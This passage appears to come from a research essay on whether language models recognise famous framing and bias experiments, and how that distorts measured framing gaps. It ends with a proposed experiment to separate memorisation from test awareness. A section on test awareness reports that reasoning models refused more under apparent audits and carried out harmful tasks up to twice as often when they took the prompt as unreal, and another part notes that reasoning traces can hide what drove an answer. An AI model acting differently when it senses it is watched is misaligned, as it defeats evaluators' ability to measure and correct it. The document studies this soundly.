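The sceptical persona's results resemble the last row of the previous table, where a model avoids the usual human answer. A model told that it is comfortable disagreeing might avoid that answer too. However, this persona also brought the choices close to an even split when the prompt didn't name the study, so it changed more than the model's response to the name.

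When the prompt didn't name the study, gpt-oss-120B may have recognised the textbook problem and settled on the sure option, or it may prefer certainty whenever expected values tie. The second explanation is simpler, because the model was just as consistent on the invented problem. Naming the study could also have acted as an instruction by drawing the model's attention to the wording. The paper proposes testing this by giving some problems the wrong label, but the test had not yet been run.

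Its other experiments are analogies, and they show that naming a study doesn't always bring out the human pattern. No condition produced a meaningful sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. But in a version of Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B agreed with a majority that misjudged the length of a line in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. In those answers it identified the correct line but then said it would follow the group, which is the response the experiment is famous for.

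### Original and edited problems in Jev

Imperatrice and colleagues compared an original gain-loss problem with an edited version, using a model called Jev. Its developer, TypeSafe, designed it for fast decisions in software, so it returns a choice and a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers collected 250 answers for each version, frame and order of the options.

Jev's choices hardly differed between the two versions. In the original version, it took the sure option in all 500 answers under the gain frame and in 485 of 500 under the loss frame. In the edited version, it took the sure option all 1,000 times. But the loss frame's effect on the gamble's probability reversed. The loss frame raised that probability by 34.3 points on average in the original version and lowered it by 10.7 points in the edited one.

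We can estimate each option's probability from Jev's published confidence scores. For two options, confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the preferred option. The gamble's estimated probability rose from about 5% to about 40% in the original problem and fell from about 31% to about 21% in the edited one. Because it stayed below 50% on average, the choices reflect little of this change.

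Jev's probabilities changed about three times as much between the two wordings of the original problem as between those of the edited one, and in the same direction as people's. If familiarity had taught Jev to treat the two wordings alike, they should have changed less in the original. The larger change is what we would expect from a model that had learned the published human results but not that both wordings should get the same answer. But the evidence comes from one original and one edited scenario, and any difference between them could be responsible. Familiarity with the human results also doesn't explain why the wording had the opposite effect in the edited problem.

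Jev's answers to a different problem show how misleading such a pair can be. In the conjunction task, the model reads a description of a person and must choose which is more probable, that the person has a certain job or that they have the job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone can't be less probable. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original and wrong in all 500 answers to the edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%.

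Even a complete contrast between two problems, which here looks like a memorised answer, can come from ordinary differences between scenarios. Imperatrice and colleagues later wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev was always right on eleven of them and always wrong on nine. If we draw two of them at random, the chance that Jev is always right on the first and always wrong on the second is 11/30 × 9/29, or about 11%. Imperatrice and colleagues agree that their result doesn't establish memorisation. Jev also got the adapted versions of three trick questions right every time, so editing doesn't always hurt.

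### Reworded classics with a correct answer

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on reworded classic problems, also provides evidence by analogy. It tested older models on conjunction problems and syllogisms, which have correct answers. In one experiment, the prompt contained a worked example followed by a new conjunction problem. The researchers varied only the example, using either the famous one about Linda, a bank teller who may also be a feminist, or a rephrased one about Bob.

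When GPT-4 Turbo answered directly, it solved 110 of the 500 problems only with the Linda example and 13 only with the Bob example, so switching from Linda to Bob lowered its accuracy by 19 percentage points. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by 47 points. The switch had no measurable effect on GPT-4o when it answered directly, but lowered its accuracy by about 8 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore make a model's answer depend more on a familiar name, though this result doesn't show whether the same happens with gain-loss problems.

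Jiang and colleagues also found that models did better when the prompt gave hints, such as the name of the fallacy or guidance on how to reason correctly. Naming the study, by contrast, widened gpt-oss-120B's framing gap. The two results come from different models and tasks, but the prompts also give the model different roles. A hint about a fallacy prompts the model to avoid a mistake, whereas naming an experiment puts it in the role of a participant, and participants often make that mistake. A fair test of recognition should include both kinds of prompt.

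The trolley problem is closer to the disease problem in that people disagree about the right answer. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) replaced the trolley with an aeroplane about to crash and found that most models' answers were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. The models may have learned a standard response to the trolley problem, but someone might instead see a moral difference between the two situations, so inconsistency alone doesn't show recall.

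Two other gain-loss studies are relevant to familiarity, but neither isolates its effect. Chandramouli and Gernand found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still showed a framing gap after reading information cards, and most of it came from the outbreak scenario. That scenario resembles the disease problem and explicitly mentions deaths, but the study didn't test which feature was responsible. Payne used symbolic problems, which had no familiar story but also no gain or loss wording.

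### What a reasoning trace can rule out

Researchers can often read a reasoning model's trace, the text it writes before answering. It seems easy to search these traces for phrases such as "framing effect" or "Asian disease problem" and count how often a model recognises the test, but no one appears to have published such a count for gain-loss problems. Kraishan, for instance, recorded how many tokens the models used for reasoning but didn't analyse the text.

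Counting how often models mention the test would give only a lower limit on how often they recognise it. According to Kraishan's summary, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that reasoning models mentioned the hints that influenced their answers only a minority of the time. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written steps can justify an answer that depended on something the steps never mention. A model could likewise recognise the disease problem and be influenced by that, but write only about survivors and probabilities.

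Suppose recognition affects 500 of a model's 1,000 answers and the traces mention it in a quarter of those cases. A search would find 125 mentions and leave 875 traces without one. Of these silent traces, 375, or 43%, would still come from answers that recognition had affected. Finding nothing in a trace would lower the probability of recognition only from 50% to 43%. (The real rate of disclosure could be higher or lower, because remembering a problem is different from reading a hint in the prompt.)

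A trace that names the framing effect isn't conclusive either, because the model may still choose for another reason. Researchers who run the model themselves could cut the trace just before the sentence that names the effect, replace that sentence with a neutral one and let the model continue. They could also insert the naming sentence into traces that lack it. If the choices stay the same, writing the name down has no effect on them, though the model may still have recognised the problem without writing that it had.

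Detecting recognition that a model doesn't write down requires looking inside the model. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activity. The probes distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Both kinds of prompt described the shortcut and had the same structure, because otherwise a probe could succeed just by detecting an extra instruction. The study covers only tasks with a computable correct answer, so it provides little evidence about ties like the one in the disease problem.

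A probe for recognition would need the same kind of control. If every famous problem in its training set mentioned a disease and no new problem did, the probe might detect only the topic. The probe should also work on famous problems left out of its training set. Huang and colleagues used the directions they found to change the models' internal activity, which cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Researchers could try to suppress recognition in a similar way and measure any change in the framing gap.

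### When a model senses a test

Most research on test awareness concerns safety, so it too is only an analogy. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* summarises work including *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), which tries to measure and adjust this awareness. Reasoning models that detected an evaluation refused more when it looked like an audit and complied more when it looked hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal.

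The effect of naming the study also varied in direction when gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups. Naming the study raised the model's refusal rate from 14% to 24% when the groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered it from 19% to 10% when the groups had made-up names and were assigned by coin flip. Each change is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the name made it clear that the fictional task was harmless.

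The effect on a framing gap would depend on what the model does when it senses a test. If it always takes the sure option in tests but follows the wording in real use, its measured gap would be

measured gap = (1 − share of prompts it takes for a test) × gap in real use

A model might have a 60-point gap in real use but none when it recognises a test. If it took 90% of the researchers' prompts for tests, they would measure a gap of only 6 points. Leaving out the study's name wouldn't solve this, since a problem with 600 people and a one-in-three chance still looks like a test. If recognising a test instead made the model answer as people do, the measured gap would be larger than the real one.

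Researchers could test this by putting the same decision inside a realistic request, such as an email from a manager choosing between two suppliers, with irregular numbers and the usual irrelevant detail. They would also need a version of equal length that is explicitly labelled as a test. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a change in the gap between framings came from the realistic setting or from the extra text.

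### An experiment to separate the explanations

One gain-loss experiment could combine these separate pieces of evidence. Researchers would use the original disease problem and perhaps 20 new problems with the same structure. They would present the new problems without a label, labelled as a replication of a framing study, labelled as a replication of an unrelated study, and inside realistic requests. Calling the framing study "Tversky and Kahneman (1981)" would keep the word "framing" out of the prompt, where it could act as an instruction.

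The table shows where each explanation predicts a framing gap, assuming that a model recognises the concept only when the prompt names the study:

| What the model does | Original, no label | New, no label | New, framing study named | New, unrelated study named | New, realistic request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the two wordings as equivalent | None | None | None | None | None |
| Recalls one answer to the original, otherwise follows the wording | None | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
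| Recalls the concept and takes the sure option, otherwise follows the wording | Gap | Gap | None | Gap | Gap |
| Acts out the human result when told of the study, otherwise takes the sure option | None | None | Gap | None | None |
| Takes the sure option in anything that looks like a test, otherwise follows the wording | None | None | None | None | Gap |

A model that always takes the sure option would match the first row, so the problems should also vary the gamble's chance of success. A model that recognises the concept without a label would also show no gap in the researchers' unlabelled problems, so it might look like one that treats the wordings as equivalent. The experiment therefore also needs the edited traces or a way of suppressing recognition inside the model.

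If a model answers each of 20 new problems 30 times in each frame, and the answers are independent, the margin of error on the average gap would be at most about 6 points. If the original problem also gets 600 answers per frame, the whole experiment would take 6,000 answers per model.

To test the remedies, researchers would run the experiment with and without step-by-step prompting, or with a reasoning model's thinking on and off. If reasoning closes the gap on the disease problem but not on the new ones, it probably helps the model recall a known answer. If it also closes the gap in realistic requests, and the gap stays closed when they suppress recognition, the model is more likely to be working out that the two wordings describe the same outcomes.
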